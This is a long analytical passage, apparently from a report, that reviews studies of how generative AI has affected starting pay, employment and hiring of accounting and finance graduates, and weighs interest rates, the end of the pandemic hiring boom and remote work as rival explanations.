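Large employers have mostly announced training without publishing results. In 2024 a JPMorgan executive said that everyone joining its asset and wealth management business that year would learn to write AI prompts. In August 2025 PwC's head of AI assurance told Business Insider that new recruits would be doing the work of today's managers within three years. AI would handle routine audit tasks, and more of the recruits' training would focus on critical thinking and professional scepticism. This is the "faster progress" solution, but it is a forecast, and PwC was also planning to hire fewer graduates.

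A large firm such as PwC could test its training at little cost. It could have half of a year's recruits, chosen at random, prepare their first 20 reconciliations by hand while the other half used AI from the start. Six months later, both groups would review two files with planted errors, the first with AI and the second without it. If the recruits who started with AI found as many errors as the others in both files, the firm could drop the manual work with more confidence. If they did worse without AI, the firm would know that some of the routine work was worth keeping as training, even at a loss.

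## What graduates earn

A degree can also lose value if graduates' pay falls. Studies of pay since ChatGPT's release seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure different things. One finds lower wages in jobs exposed to AI, another finds higher earnings, and payroll records show little change in base pay.

### Four measures of pay

Advertised pay is what employers offer in job advertisements, and starting pay is what new hires receive. The average earnings of all graduates also include those with no job or a job outside their field. The lifetime return to a degree is how much more someone earns over a career because of it, minus the cost of studying.

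Starting pay for analysts and average earnings for finance graduates can move in opposite directions. Suppose that in one year employers hire 90 of 100 finance graduates as analysts at $65,000 each, and the other ten find no work. The class earns $58,500 on average. Three years later, employers hire only 75 of 100 graduates as analysts, at $70,000 each. Another ten take shop jobs at $35,000, and 15 find no work. Analysts' starting pay, which is all that a survey of their employers would measure, has risen by almost 8%, but average earnings for the class have fallen by 4%, to $56,000.

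Average starting pay also rises if employers simply stop recruiting for their lowest-paid graduate jobs.

The New York Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, publishes unemployment and pay for each college major in a single table, but the two measures cover different groups of graduates. The unemployment rates cover graduates aged 22 to 27, including those with higher degrees, while the median wages cover only full-time workers whose highest degree is a bachelor's. An accountant who took a master's to reach the 150 credit hours for a CPA licence therefore counts towards the unemployment rate but not the pay figure.

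### How a degree subject gets an exposure score

Exposure scores describe occupations, so researchers have to work out a score for each degree from the jobs its graduates do:

exposure of a degree = sum of (share of graduates in each occupation × that occupation's exposure)

For example, suppose 70% of a university's accounting graduates become accountants (exposure 0.6), 20% become managers (0.4) and 10% work in shops (0.2). The degree's score is (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.52.

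The Federal Reserve's 2025 note ranked 136 fields of study by their exposure to language models, using surveys of US graduates of all ages from 2013 to 2021. Accounting was the sixth most exposed, at 1.58 standard deviations above the average field, and financial management was tenth, at 1.35. The note's occupation scores come from asking freelance workers how closely language modelling relates to the abilities that jobs require. Astronomy ranked first and mathematics teaching fourth, although few people would expect AI to replace astronomers or maths teachers before accountants. The ranking is better evidence that accountants' work involves a lot of language and reasoning than that their jobs are at risk.

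The choice of years also matters. Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, used the jobs that graduates aged 22 to 27 held between 2009 and 2019, before generative AI could have affected where they worked. Goldman Sachs, in an analysis described by Fortune (2026), scored more than 180 majors for automation risk using the jobs graduates held from 2022 to 2024.

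More recent data describe today's careers better, but they can hide a decline in graduates' job prospects. If the share of the university's graduates who become accountants falls from 70% to 50%, and the others go to work in shops, the score drops from 0.52 to 0.44, which makes the degree look safer even though the drop comes from graduates doing worse.

An average score also doesn't show how many careers a degree leads to. NOTUS's *Which College Majors Have the Best (and Worst) Career Paths?* lists accounting among the majors that tend to lead to one obvious career. If accounting firms cut back, accounting graduates may have fewer alternatives than graduates whose degree has the same average score but leads to many occupations.

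### Employment by subject

Graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI have had more trouble finding work. The Economist's *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* (2026) analysed surveys of new US graduates collected by the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE). Between 2022 and 2024, the share in full-time work fell by 6.6 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of subjects and by 1.5 points in the least exposed fifth.

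The 6.6-point fall is a poor guide to accounting. The most exposed subjects in The Economist's analysis include computer science, computer engineering and information science, where hiring has been especially weak. The share in full-time work also falls if more graduates stay on for a master's degree, as many accounting students do. Studies also differ on which subjects are exposed. The Economist puts philosophy in the least exposed fifth, while the Federal Reserve's note ranks the philosophy of science as the seventh most exposed.

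Employment rates also don't measure what employed graduates earned. Orr, Tucker and Warren designed *Graduating into Disruption* to cover both employment and pay. They score each major's exposure to AI using the jobs its graduates held before language models were common, then use Census Bureau data to track graduates' employment and earnings at fixed times after graduation. They also compare majors that lead to a few exposed occupations with majors that offer less exposed alternatives, a comparison particularly relevant to accounting.

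Accounting and finance graduates have done fairly well in employment and pay. Morris, of Georgetown University's Center on Education and the Workforce, puts both majors in the group with low unemployment and high pay, relative to early-career benchmarks of 5.3% unemployment and median earnings of $56,000 in 2021–23. Recent computer science graduates, whose subject is also highly exposed to AI, had an unemployment rate of 7%, according to CBS News' *These college majors have the highest earning potential and lowest unemployment rates*. Employ America, a research group, compared unemployment with the Federal Reserve note's exposure scores and found that the most exposed majors did not consistently have the highest unemployment.

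Much of this evidence is from before AI agents could do long accounting tasks. The New York Fed reports that unemployment among recent graduates in all subjects was about 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026. Underemployment, which counts graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree, was 41.5%.

If AI were pushing graduates out of their fields, more of them should be working in occupations that are unusual for their degree. Eckhardt and Goldschlag identified the three most common occupational groups for each degree before the pandemic and found that the share of young graduates working in them had changed little by 2024. However, their data put degrees into only 39 groups, so a change among accounting graduates might not show up in the figures for business graduates as a whole. The comparison would also miss a move from a well-paid job to a badly paid one in the same occupational group.

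Graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI earn the most. This is poor evidence that AI has raised their pay, because exposed occupations already tended to pay well. Enrolment in the most exposed degrees was 8% higher in 2025 than in 2017, and enrolment in business degrees rose between 2024 and 2025. If the number of jobs doesn't keep up, the extra graduates could push starting pay down, regardless of AI's effect.

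### Exposed courses and first jobs

In their study of unemployment claims and graduate careers, Frank and colleagues tested whether graduates who had studied more of what AI can do have had a harder time since ChatGPT's release, as they should have if AI had made the content of a degree less valuable. They compared the learning objectives in three million US course syllabi with the tasks in O*NET, giving more weight to tasks that language models could speed up. A course on applying tax rules, for example, would probably score higher than one on sculpture. They then linked the scores to the online profiles of about 1.26 million graduates who had started a first job within three years.

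After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses were one standard deviation more exposed to AI found work about 0.02 standard deviations sooner. If the standard deviation of search times were ten months, that would be about six days. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size, because one would expect these graduates to take longer to find work if AI had made their courses useless.

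In the October 2026 version, Frank and colleagues also report higher first-job pay for these graduates when they entered highly exposed occupations, but their coefficients show only that a pay disadvantage shrank. In jobs one standard deviation more exposed than average, graduates whose courses were one standard deviation more exposed earned 0.020 standard deviations less than others before ChatGPT and 0.005 less afterwards.

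Exposed jobs lost much of their pay advantage. Before ChatGPT, a first job with one standard deviation more exposure paid 0.089 standard deviations more, after adjustment for factors such as the graduate's university and field. Afterwards, this premium fell by about 70%, to 0.027. Studying exposed material offset a little of the loss.

The pay figures are estimates by Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the profiles. Its model predicts a salary from details such as job title, seniority, employer and location. If two new auditors have the same title at the same office but one negotiated $5,000 more, the estimates are unlikely to reflect the difference. A gain in estimated pay therefore mostly means that graduates got jobs with better-paying titles, employers or locations.

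The latest syllabi are from 2017, so the score for someone who graduated in 2023 reflects what their department taught between 2014 and 2017. This rules out courses on ChatGPT as an explanation, but it also prevents the study from showing whether teaching students to use AI helps them. The fields of study are also broad, so accounting, finance and marketing graduates from the same university probably share a score.

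Frank and colleagues don't claim to have found a causal effect. Students choose their courses, and those who took more analytical ones may have been better at finding jobs or had more useful contacts. Still, the results are evidence against the strong version of the fifth premise, that employers no longer place any value on knowledge that an AI model also has.

### Why the wage studies disagree

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compared US occupations with different levels of exposure to generative AI before and after ChatGPT's release. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with different data and got the opposite result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the ADP payroll records in which they had found fewer young workers in exposed jobs.

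| Study | Pay measured | Data run to | Exposed jobs relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | Median hourly wage, official data | 2025 | 4.9% lower |
| Azar and colleagues | Pay in job advertisements | June 2026 | 8.7% lower |
| Azar and colleagues | Starting pay, partly estimated | June 2026 | 10.8% lower |
| Chen and colleagues | Average weekly earnings | August 2025 | $89 a week higher, in 2010 prices |
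| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base pay of full-time staff | June 2026 | Little change |

Azar and colleagues' percentages compare an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the 10th. These are relative changes, so an accountant's pay did not necessarily fall. If real pay in the less exposed occupation had risen by 6%, a relative loss of 4.9% would still leave real pay in the more exposed one about 1% higher than before.

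The three results from Azar and colleagues are consistent with one another. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, so a weaker market should affect new offers first. The official figures cover everyone in the occupation, including accountants with 20 years in the job, and show the smallest fall.

The starting-pay figure and Frank and colleagues' study both rely on Revelio's estimates, so they are not independent evidence that jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind other jobs. The official wages and advertised pay are more useful for confirming this because neither relies on those estimates.

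#### Who is in the comparison

Azar and colleagues studied only industries that rely heavily on office work, including finance, professional services and information, so their results are more relevant to a bank or an accounting firm than to a factory's accounts department. They compared occupations within the same industry, which means a bad year for banks would not by itself explain the results.

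However, one of their sectors also includes cleaners and security guards, whose jobs have little exposure to AI. If a shortage of these workers had pushed up their wages, office workers' pay in the same sector would have fallen relative to theirs even without AI. Azar and colleagues checked for this by allowing for yearly changes specific to each occupation, and the results held up. They also adjusted for how suitable each occupation is for remote work.

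Chen and colleagues studied all industries using a monthly household survey. They counted an occupation as exposed if people had used Claude for an above-median share of its tasks. They then compared exposed occupations with a mix of less exposed ones, weighted to match the exposed occupations' earlier trend. This method, synthetic difference-in-differences, helps when the two groups were already on different trends.

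#### Dollars, averages and top earners

Chen and colleagues measured the change in dollars, while Azar and colleagues measured it in percentages. Exposed occupations pay more to begin with, so equal percentage rises widen the gap in dollars. If a job paying $1,000 a week and one paying $600 both get a 6% rise, the first gains $60 and the second $36, and the gap grows by $24. Matching on earlier pay paths reduces this problem, but a burst of economy-wide pay growth could bring it back.

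The raw figures also show a smaller gap than the estimated $89. From December 2022 to August 2025, weekly earnings rose by about $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and by about $60 in the less exposed half, a difference of $45. The rest of the estimate depends on which earlier months and comparison occupations the method chose and how it weighted them.

A change in the survey may also have exaggerated the increase. Until April 2024, the survey recorded anyone who earned more than $2,884 a week as earning exactly that amount. It then began recording top earners at the average for the highest-paid 3%. If one in ten financial managers is in that top group, and their recorded pay goes from $2,884 to $4,000, the average for all financial managers rises by about $112 a week even if nobody gets a raise. Earnings in exposed occupations rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025, when this change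 would have had its effect. The median wage that Azar and colleagues used is much less sensitive to the highest salaries.

Weekly earnings also depend on hours. An analyst who works 44 hours a week instead of 40 at the same hourly wage earns 10% more.

#### Base pay and bonuses

The payroll study covers full-time staff and measures base pay, excluding bonuses. This makes little difference for bookkeepers but could hide most of a change in a young investment banker's pay. If a first-year analyst's base salary stays at $110,000 while the bonus falls from $60,000 to $40,000, total pay drops by 12%.

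Large employers often set graduate salaries by job grade, and the ADP sample contains many large employers. An accounting firm that pays new auditors $70,000 can respond to AI by hiring 70 instead of 100 at the same salary. Its total pay to that year's graduates would then be 30% lower. Average earnings for the whole graduating class can therefore fall even if pay is stable for those who get jobs.

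The two studies on employment are harder to reconcile. Azar and colleagues found lower pay and no detectable change in the number of jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer jobs for workers aged 22 to 25 and little change in their pay. Age may partly explain the difference, since Azar and colleagues' result covers workers of all ages.

#### Fewer offers from other employers

Azar and colleagues suggest how pay could fall without job losses. People in occupations more exposed to AI became less likely to move straight to another employer, but no more likely to leave work for long. The yearly rate of direct moves fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. An audit senior who gets fewer offers from other companies has less leverage to ask for a raise.

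By 2026, the same difference in exposure was associated with starting pay about 7.5% lower in junior posts and 3.2% lower in mid-level posts, with no clear change in senior posts. Starting pay was also lower for juniors over 40, so the kind of job seems to matter, not only the worker's age. This fits the idea that AI is better at routine work than at work requiring experience, though a general slowdown in hiring would also reduce people's chances of moving.

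Azar and colleagues' estimate is, on balance, more convincing for accounting and finance than the one it conflicts with. It uses medians and percentages, compares jobs within the relevant industries, and is supported by pay data from different sources. But the headline estimates combine many occupations, so accountants' pay could have done better or worse than the average.

### Starting salaries in the United States

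NACE's *Winter 2026 Salary Survey* (2026) asked employers in October and November 2025 what they expected to pay the class of 2026. The average for accountants, auditors, financial analysts and tax specialists together was $67,554, up 1.5% from a year earlier. US prices were rising by nearly 3% a year at the time, so this would be a small pay cut after inflation.

Finance also had the smallest increase of any group of jobs whose projected pay rose. Pay was projected to rise by 7.7% for office and administrative support and by 9.1% for computer occupations. Both are also highly exposed to AI, so exposure alone is a poor explanation for finance's small increase.

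Business graduates as a whole did better, with projected average pay of $68,873, up 5.5%. This figure groups graduates by degree, whereas the earlier figure is for a kind of job. An accounting graduate who goes into sales, where projected pay rose by 12.3%, is therefore included in this figure but not the earlier one.

About 61% of the employers surveyed planned to hire finance graduates and 59% planned to hire accounting graduates, which put both among the five most sought-after majors. These percentages don't measure how many graduates each employer planned to hire, so an employer that cut its intake from 100 to ten would still count as hiring. The survey had only 150 responses, including three from accounting firms and 17 from employers in finance, insurance and real estate, so the averages could change if a few large recruiters joined or left. Its pay figures also exclude bonuses and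 overtime.

These are projections, and NACE will not publish what the class of 2026 actually earned until summer 2027. For the class of 2024, the actual average across all subjects was $65,677, according to Washington State University's *Average Starting Salary for Class of 2024 Shows Mild Gain*. That was an increase of 2.2%, down from more than 7% in each of the two previous years.

At the University of Houston, pay varies more among finance graduates than among accounting graduates. The university's *Undergraduate Employment Statistics* gives average accepted salaries in 2023–24 of $70,774 for accounting and $75,067 for finance, and finance majors have long earned more. The standard deviation was about $9,500 in accounting and almost $20,000 in finance, so a finance graduate's pay depends more on which job they get. Only about 82 accounting and 119 finance graduates reported a salary, and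 those with good offers may have been more likely to do so.

### Starting salaries in Norway and Sweden

The large accounting firms in Norway have raised starting pay slowly. *AI sätter stopp för lönefesten på Big 4* (Colliander, 2026) cites a survey by the newspaper Dagens Næringsliv in which PwC and EY offered new graduates 600,000 Norwegian kroner a year, KPMG about 590,000 and Deloitte 580,000. Most of the firms paid about 560,000 in 2023, and a rise from that to 600,000 over three years is about 2.3% a year. A newly qualified teacher with a master's degree is guaranteed 655,800 kroner, although the accounting firms, unlike schools, pay new recruits for overtime.

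In Sweden, the union Akavia recommends that new business and economics graduates ask for at least 36,600 Swedish kronor a month in 2026. The Big Four typically start graduates at 31,000 to 35,000, which is 4% to 15% less. Akavia wants higher pay for its members, so the gap does not prove that the firms pay less than other employers.

Colliander partly blames AI for the slow growth and notes that every Big Four firm except KPMG has slowed its graduate recruitment. The AI explanation is plausible, but the Norwegian figures alone can't confirm it because they don't include the growth in starting pay since 2023 for jobs less exposed to AI.

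### The return over a career

A lower starting salary matters much more if the gap lasts. Suppose an accountant starts on $3,000 a year less than someone who graduated earlier. If the gap closes steadily over seven years, the total loss is about $12,000. If it stays the same for 40 years, the loss is $120,000. Americans who graduated into past recessions mostly caught up within about seven years, but they had an economic recovery to help them. Accountants may not catch up in the same way if an AI agent now does their junior tasks, unless the job changes or they move into work that pays for experience.

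Researchers can't yet measure the lifetime return to a degree for anyone who graduated after ChatGPT's release, and even earlier graduates' careers are hard to compare. *College Majors and Earnings Growth* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, followed the same people over many years and found that pay for engineering and computer science graduates grew at least as fast as pay for graduates in subjects such as the humanities and education. An earlier study by David Deming and Kadeem Noray compared different generations of graduates and found that pay grew more slowly for engineering and computer science graduates than for others. The pay of today's 45-year-old accountants is a similarly uncertain guide to what this year's graduates will earn at that age, because those accountants learned the job by doing work that AI can now do.

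## Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work as rival explanations

The sixth premise is that AI caused the changes in hiring and pay. Many of the studies supporting the earlier premises compare the job market before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, several other changes that could have hurt young office workers had begun, and they affected many of the same occupations as AI.

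### Why November 2022 is a poor dividing line

The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. By the summer of 2023 it had raised them by more than five percentage points, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring boom, and working from home had become normal in many offices. Frank and colleagues also point to a tax change. From 2022, US companies had to spread the cost of domestic research, including software developers' salaries, over five years instead of deducting it at once. The change hardly affects accounting firms, but it could lower the average for accountants' exposure quintile, which also includes software developers.

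ChatGPT's release changed public awareness of language models more than it changed their abilities. Frank and colleagues cite estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, of the length of task that models can complete half of the time. That length doubled roughly every seven months from 2019, and has doubled closer to every three months since 2024. The models' abilities did not jump in November 2022 in a way that would explain a sudden change in hiring.

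Businesses also needed more than a public chatbot, and Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) note in *Looking for the Ladder* that the tools for wider use came later. Companies could not build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and ChatGPT Enterprise, which came with privacy and security assurances, followed in August 2023. In a Census Bureau survey at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Iscenko and Curto Millet are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in AI not being blamed for job losses, but these dates are easy to check.

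The delay is probably longer in accounting. Large US firms often recruit a year or more ahead, so many people who joined in autumn 2023 had offers before ChatGPT was released. A drop in that year's intake would therefore be weak evidence that AI reduced hiring.

### Unemployment claims

To find out when conditions worsened, Frank and colleagues used monthly records of US unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. They estimated the chance that a worker in each broad occupation group and state was claiming benefits, which they call unemployment risk. To approximate a month, they multiplied one week's claimants by four. This counts someone who claims all month four times, so the changes over time are more reliable than the levels.

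| Occupational group | 2015–19 | 2020–21 | 2022 | 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial operations | 3.1% | 5.7% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| Office and administrative support | 3.3% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Computer and mathematical | 3.8% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Construction | 11.8% | 16.9% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

Accountants, financial analysts and loan officers belong to the business and financial group, whose risk was 39% higher in 2023–25 than in 2022 but still lower than before the pandemic. The same is true of the office group, which includes bookkeeping clerks. Because 2022 was an unusually good year, at least part of the increase was a return to normal. Only the computer group was clearly worse off in 2023–25 than in 2015–19.

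The quarterly figures show that risk in the most exposed occupations started rising in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT's release. If AI had been driving the increase, risk should have kept rising as the models improved and more people used them.

Frank and colleagues also ran a statistical search for sudden shifts in the monthly figures, but it gives weaker support for this timing. It found a shift in April 2022 in all five exposure groups, including the least exposed. However, it also found shifts in April 2020 and April 2021, which puts the three dates 12 months apart, the minimum gap the search allowed. The actual turning point could therefore have been some months away from April 2022.

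### People who were never hired

Unemployment claims mostly miss new graduates, who often can't claim benefits because they haven't worked long enough. If an audit firm recruits 70 graduates instead of 100 and dismisses nobody, it adds no claims. The claims data are therefore consistent with the payroll records, in which employment of young workers weakened because employers hired fewer of them, but they are evidence against a wave of layoffs caused by AI.

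To study people entering work, Frank and colleagues used the online profiles of about 10.6 million graduates. For each graduating class, they compared its share of first jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all first jobs:

gap = (share of exposed first jobs − share of all first jobs) ÷ share of all first jobs

For example, if the class of 2022 took 20% of all first jobs starting in a given month but 18% of those in the most exposed occupations, its gap would be −10%.

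The classes of 2013 to 2020 all followed nearly the same path in their first two years after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 took fewer of the most exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage, a gap that began before ChatGPT's release and continued after it. There was no such gap in the least exposed jobs.

Recent classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, and this pattern was, if anything, clearer. After ChatGPT's release, the class of 2022 was under-represented in the top seven of ten salary groups. That looks more like a general shortage of good graduate jobs than an effect of AI. An analyst's job is both exposed to AI and well paid, so a finance graduate who couldn't get one would fit either explanation.

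Job advertisements also began to fall before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet examined more than 238 million US advertisements and found that those for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. Advertisements for junior and senior jobs in these occupations then fell roughly in parallel, and the junior ones stabilised sooner. Frank and colleagues cite similar findings by researchers at the New York Fed. If AI were replacing mainly beginners, junior advertisements should have fallen further than senior ones.

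### What the payroll records show after adjustments

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested several rival explanations for the 19% shortfall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI. They adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, how often its job advertisements offer remote work and what share of its workers have a degree.

The table shows the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms in the data since 2018. Each figure is employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 minus growth in the least exposed quintile. A figure of −0.179 means employment grew 17.9 percentage points less than in that quintile.

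| Adjustment | Second most exposed quintile, including financial analysts | Most exposed quintile, including accountants |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.145 | −0.179 |
| Interest-rate exposure | −0.146 | −0.178 |
| Remote work | −0.122 | −0.152 |
| Share of graduates | −0.065 (not significant) | −0.091 (borderline) |
| All three | −0.051 (not significant) | −0.080 (not significant) |

Adjusting for interest rates changes almost nothing. Adjusting for remote work removes about a sixth of the gap in the most exposed quintile, and adjusting for education removes about half. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from roughly 19 points less growth to 3 points more. That range includes both zero and the whole original gap, so the test can't show that AI had no effect.

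### Interest rates

Higher interest rates could reduce junior hiring in finance. When borrowing costs more, companies make fewer acquisitions and households take out fewer mortgages, so banks need fewer analysts and loan officers. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that 38% of workers in the quintile most exposed to AI were in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. They consider these sectors especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more sharply than others in early 2020, too early for generative AI to be the cause.

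A general hiring freeze could also look like a problem specific to beginners. Suppose an occupation has the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and hires nobody for a year. The 22-year-olds turn 23 and nobody replaces them, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter. The number of workers aged 26 to 30 stays the same, because the 25-year-olds who turn 26 replace the 30-year-olds who turn 31. Young workers therefore seem to have suffered most, even though the freeze applied equally to every age.

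This probably explains some of the gap, but it doesn't explain all of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that people enter younger, and hiring of young workers in exposed jobs fell by more than the ordinary ageing of the group would imply.

#### ChatGPT and interest rates in the same calculation

Frank and colleagues tested how much of the change in unemployment risk interest rates alone could explain. In their calculations, a fully exposed occupation has 66% lower risk than an unexposed one when the Federal Reserve's rate is zero, but only 19% lower when the rate is 5%. Rising rates can therefore account for most of the narrowing of the risk gap between exposed and less exposed occupations since early 2022.

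They then estimated the effect of ChatGPT's release with and without this relationship. Exposed occupations appeared to get much worse after the release when the relationship was left out. Including it made the apparent effect disappear, and exposure after ChatGPT then explained less than 0.1% of the variation in unemployment risk.

In these data, the Federal Reserve's rate was above 3% in only two months before ChatGPT's release, October and November 2022. High interest rates and the availability of ChatGPT therefore almost always occur together, and the calculation can barely separate their effects. Frank and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that interest rates caused the change. Their result does show that a study that ignores interest rates could easily attribute their effect to AI.

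#### Comparing occupations and industries

Another approach is to check whether the jobs most exposed to AI are also the most sensitive to interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) finds that jobs more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers in exposed jobs also did worse than average whether their occupation's sensitivity to interest rates was high or low.

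The near-identical figures of −0.179 and −0.178 are weaker evidence against the interest-rate explanation than they look, and more so for finance than for most fields. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make or build things. It is less detailed than the AI exposure scores and doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones. If it misses the effect of a slump in mergers on first-year analysts, adjusting for the measure can't remove that effect.

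A Census Bureau study, *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), avoids some of these problems by comparing industries. It used official hiring records to follow workers aged 22 to 24. In the fifth of industry and state combinations most exposed to AI, their adjusted employment fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. Fewer hires were the main cause, and the pattern appeared in most sectors.

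Tucker found that industries with high AI exposure were not unusually sensitive to unexpected changes in interest rates. Such changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025. If that share applies to the 12% decline, interest rates account for at most about 3 percentage points of it. They do not explain why hiring dropped so quickly when ChatGPT was released.

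The speed of that drop is also hard to explain with AI. Few employers could have automated junior work within weeks, though some may have stopped hiring because they expected to automate that work. Some of Tucker's other comparisons show changes that began around the start of the pandemic, which makes the break in November 2022 less clear than it first appears.

Interest rates explain the start of the decline better than its continuation. The gap in the payroll records kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had begun to fall. With the payroll study's broadest controls, which account for anything that affected a whole firm in a given month, the gap became notable only in 2024. This timing would fit a mix of causes, with interest rates mattering more in 2022 and 2023 and AI mattering more later.

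#### Evidence from Sweden and Canada

Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released. ProMarket describes a study of every advertisement on the country's public job portal that uses this gap to separate the effect of higher rates from that of ChatGPT, and finds little evidence that ChatGPT had an effect. Yet Swedish employers highly exposed to AI hired far fewer 22- to 25-year-olds. The advertisements cover workers of all ages, so employers could hire fewer young people without advertising fewer jobs.

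If a general slowdown is to blame, young people should also have struggled in jobs that AI barely affects. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and it saw no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that US unemployment rose by similar amounts among young graduates and young people without degrees, although the graduates' jobs were far more exposed.

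These findings make it unlikely that AI explains most of the difficulty young people have had finding work, but they do not rule out a smaller effect in particular occupations. The Economic Policy Institute also found that US employment in management, business and financial occupations grew by 4.9% between 2023 and 2026, but that figure covers workers of all ages.

### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

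Occupations exposed to AI had done unusually well during the pandemic, partly because people could do the work at home. Some of the later decline may have been a return to normal. A firm that usually recruited 100 juniors but took on 130 in a boom year would record a 23% fall when it went back to 100, even if nothing else had changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much of the decline could be a reversal of gains made during the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile of jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed quintile between 2018–19 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points reversed the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level.

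The number of workers aged 22 to 25 was back to about its pre-boom level by November 2022. If employers had only been correcting for the hiring boom, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. Everyone who was 22 to 25 in mid-2021 had also left that age group by mid-2025, so juniors hired in the boom no longer affect the count directly. They could still affect it indirectly if a firm with too many 28-year-old seniors needs fewer new recruits.

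The collapse in technology hiring is also a poor explanation. The gap was almost the same when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they left out technology firms. This makes the change in the tax treatment of research an unlikely cause too. But the large pre-trend shows that exposed and less exposed occupations could move far apart without language models.

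### Remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a rival explanation, which is remote work. It examines 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Juniors' share of new hires fell in all four countries from late 2022, to about 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

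Remote work can make juniors less attractive to hire because they need supervision and learn from the people around them. A new auditor who could get a senior's answer about an odd invoice within a minute in the office may need to send a message, wait and join a video call when working from home. Lambert and Schindler cite research in which software engineers received 18% more feedback when they sat near their colleagues, and younger and newer staff benefited most.

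Their model of hiring treats a junior as an investment:

value of a junior = (yearly surplus + promotion rate × value of a senior) ÷ (interest rate + promotion rate + leaving rate)

A junior's yearly surplus is the value of their work minus their wage and the cost of supervising them. Suppose this surplus is $10,000, a senior is worth $200,000 to the firm, the interest rate is 5%, and each year 20% of juniors become seniors and 15% leave. A junior is then worth ($10,000 + 0.20 × $200,000) ÷ (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.15), or $125,000. If remote work adds $5,000 a year to the cost of supervision and slows learning so that only 15% become seniors each year, a junior's value drops to ($5,000 + 0.15 × $200,000) ÷ (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15), or $100,000.

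In the model, firms hire more of whichever kind of worker is worth more to them. If juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit and a senior's value doesn't change, the junior share of new hires in this example falls from 38% to 33%.

#### Separating remote work from AI

The occupations best suited to remote work tend to be the ones most exposed to AI. Across 683 occupations, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, and accountants are near the top of both. A study that measures only remote work or only AI exposure may therefore include the other's effect in its estimate.

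Lambert and Schindler first estimated the effects of remote work and AI separately. Within firms, one standard deviation more exposure to remote work was associated with a fall of about 1.9 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. For AI exposure, the fall was about 1.6 points. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work was still about 1.6 points, but that of AI shrank to less than half a point and was often not statistically significant.

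A comparison of financial analysts with construction carpenters illustrates the size of the remote-work effect. By 2025, about one in 20 financial analyst hires had shifted from a junior to a more senior worker, relative to carpenters. About one in 33 job advertisements had shifted to asking for more than three years' experience.

They also compared companies that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with companies that had not, but whose occupations were similarly exposed to remote work and AI. The companies that offered remote work later moved further away from juniors, by about 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. This strengthens the case for remote work as an explanation, though these companies may differ in other ways, such as being quicker to reorganise.

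Lambert and Schindler took their remote-work scores from real job advertisements, but had no comparable measure of which companies used AI. Their AI scores come from judgements about what language models might be able to do. When two causes are closely related, a statistical analysis tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that is measured better. The researchers' simulations suggest that random errors in the AI scores are very unlikely to explain their results, but the scores could also contain systematic errors. For example, bank and hospital jobs might get similar scores even if banks adopted AI much faster.

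#### Why the payroll study disagrees

In the payroll records, adjusting for the same remote-work scores reduced the gap only from 17.9 points to 15.2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

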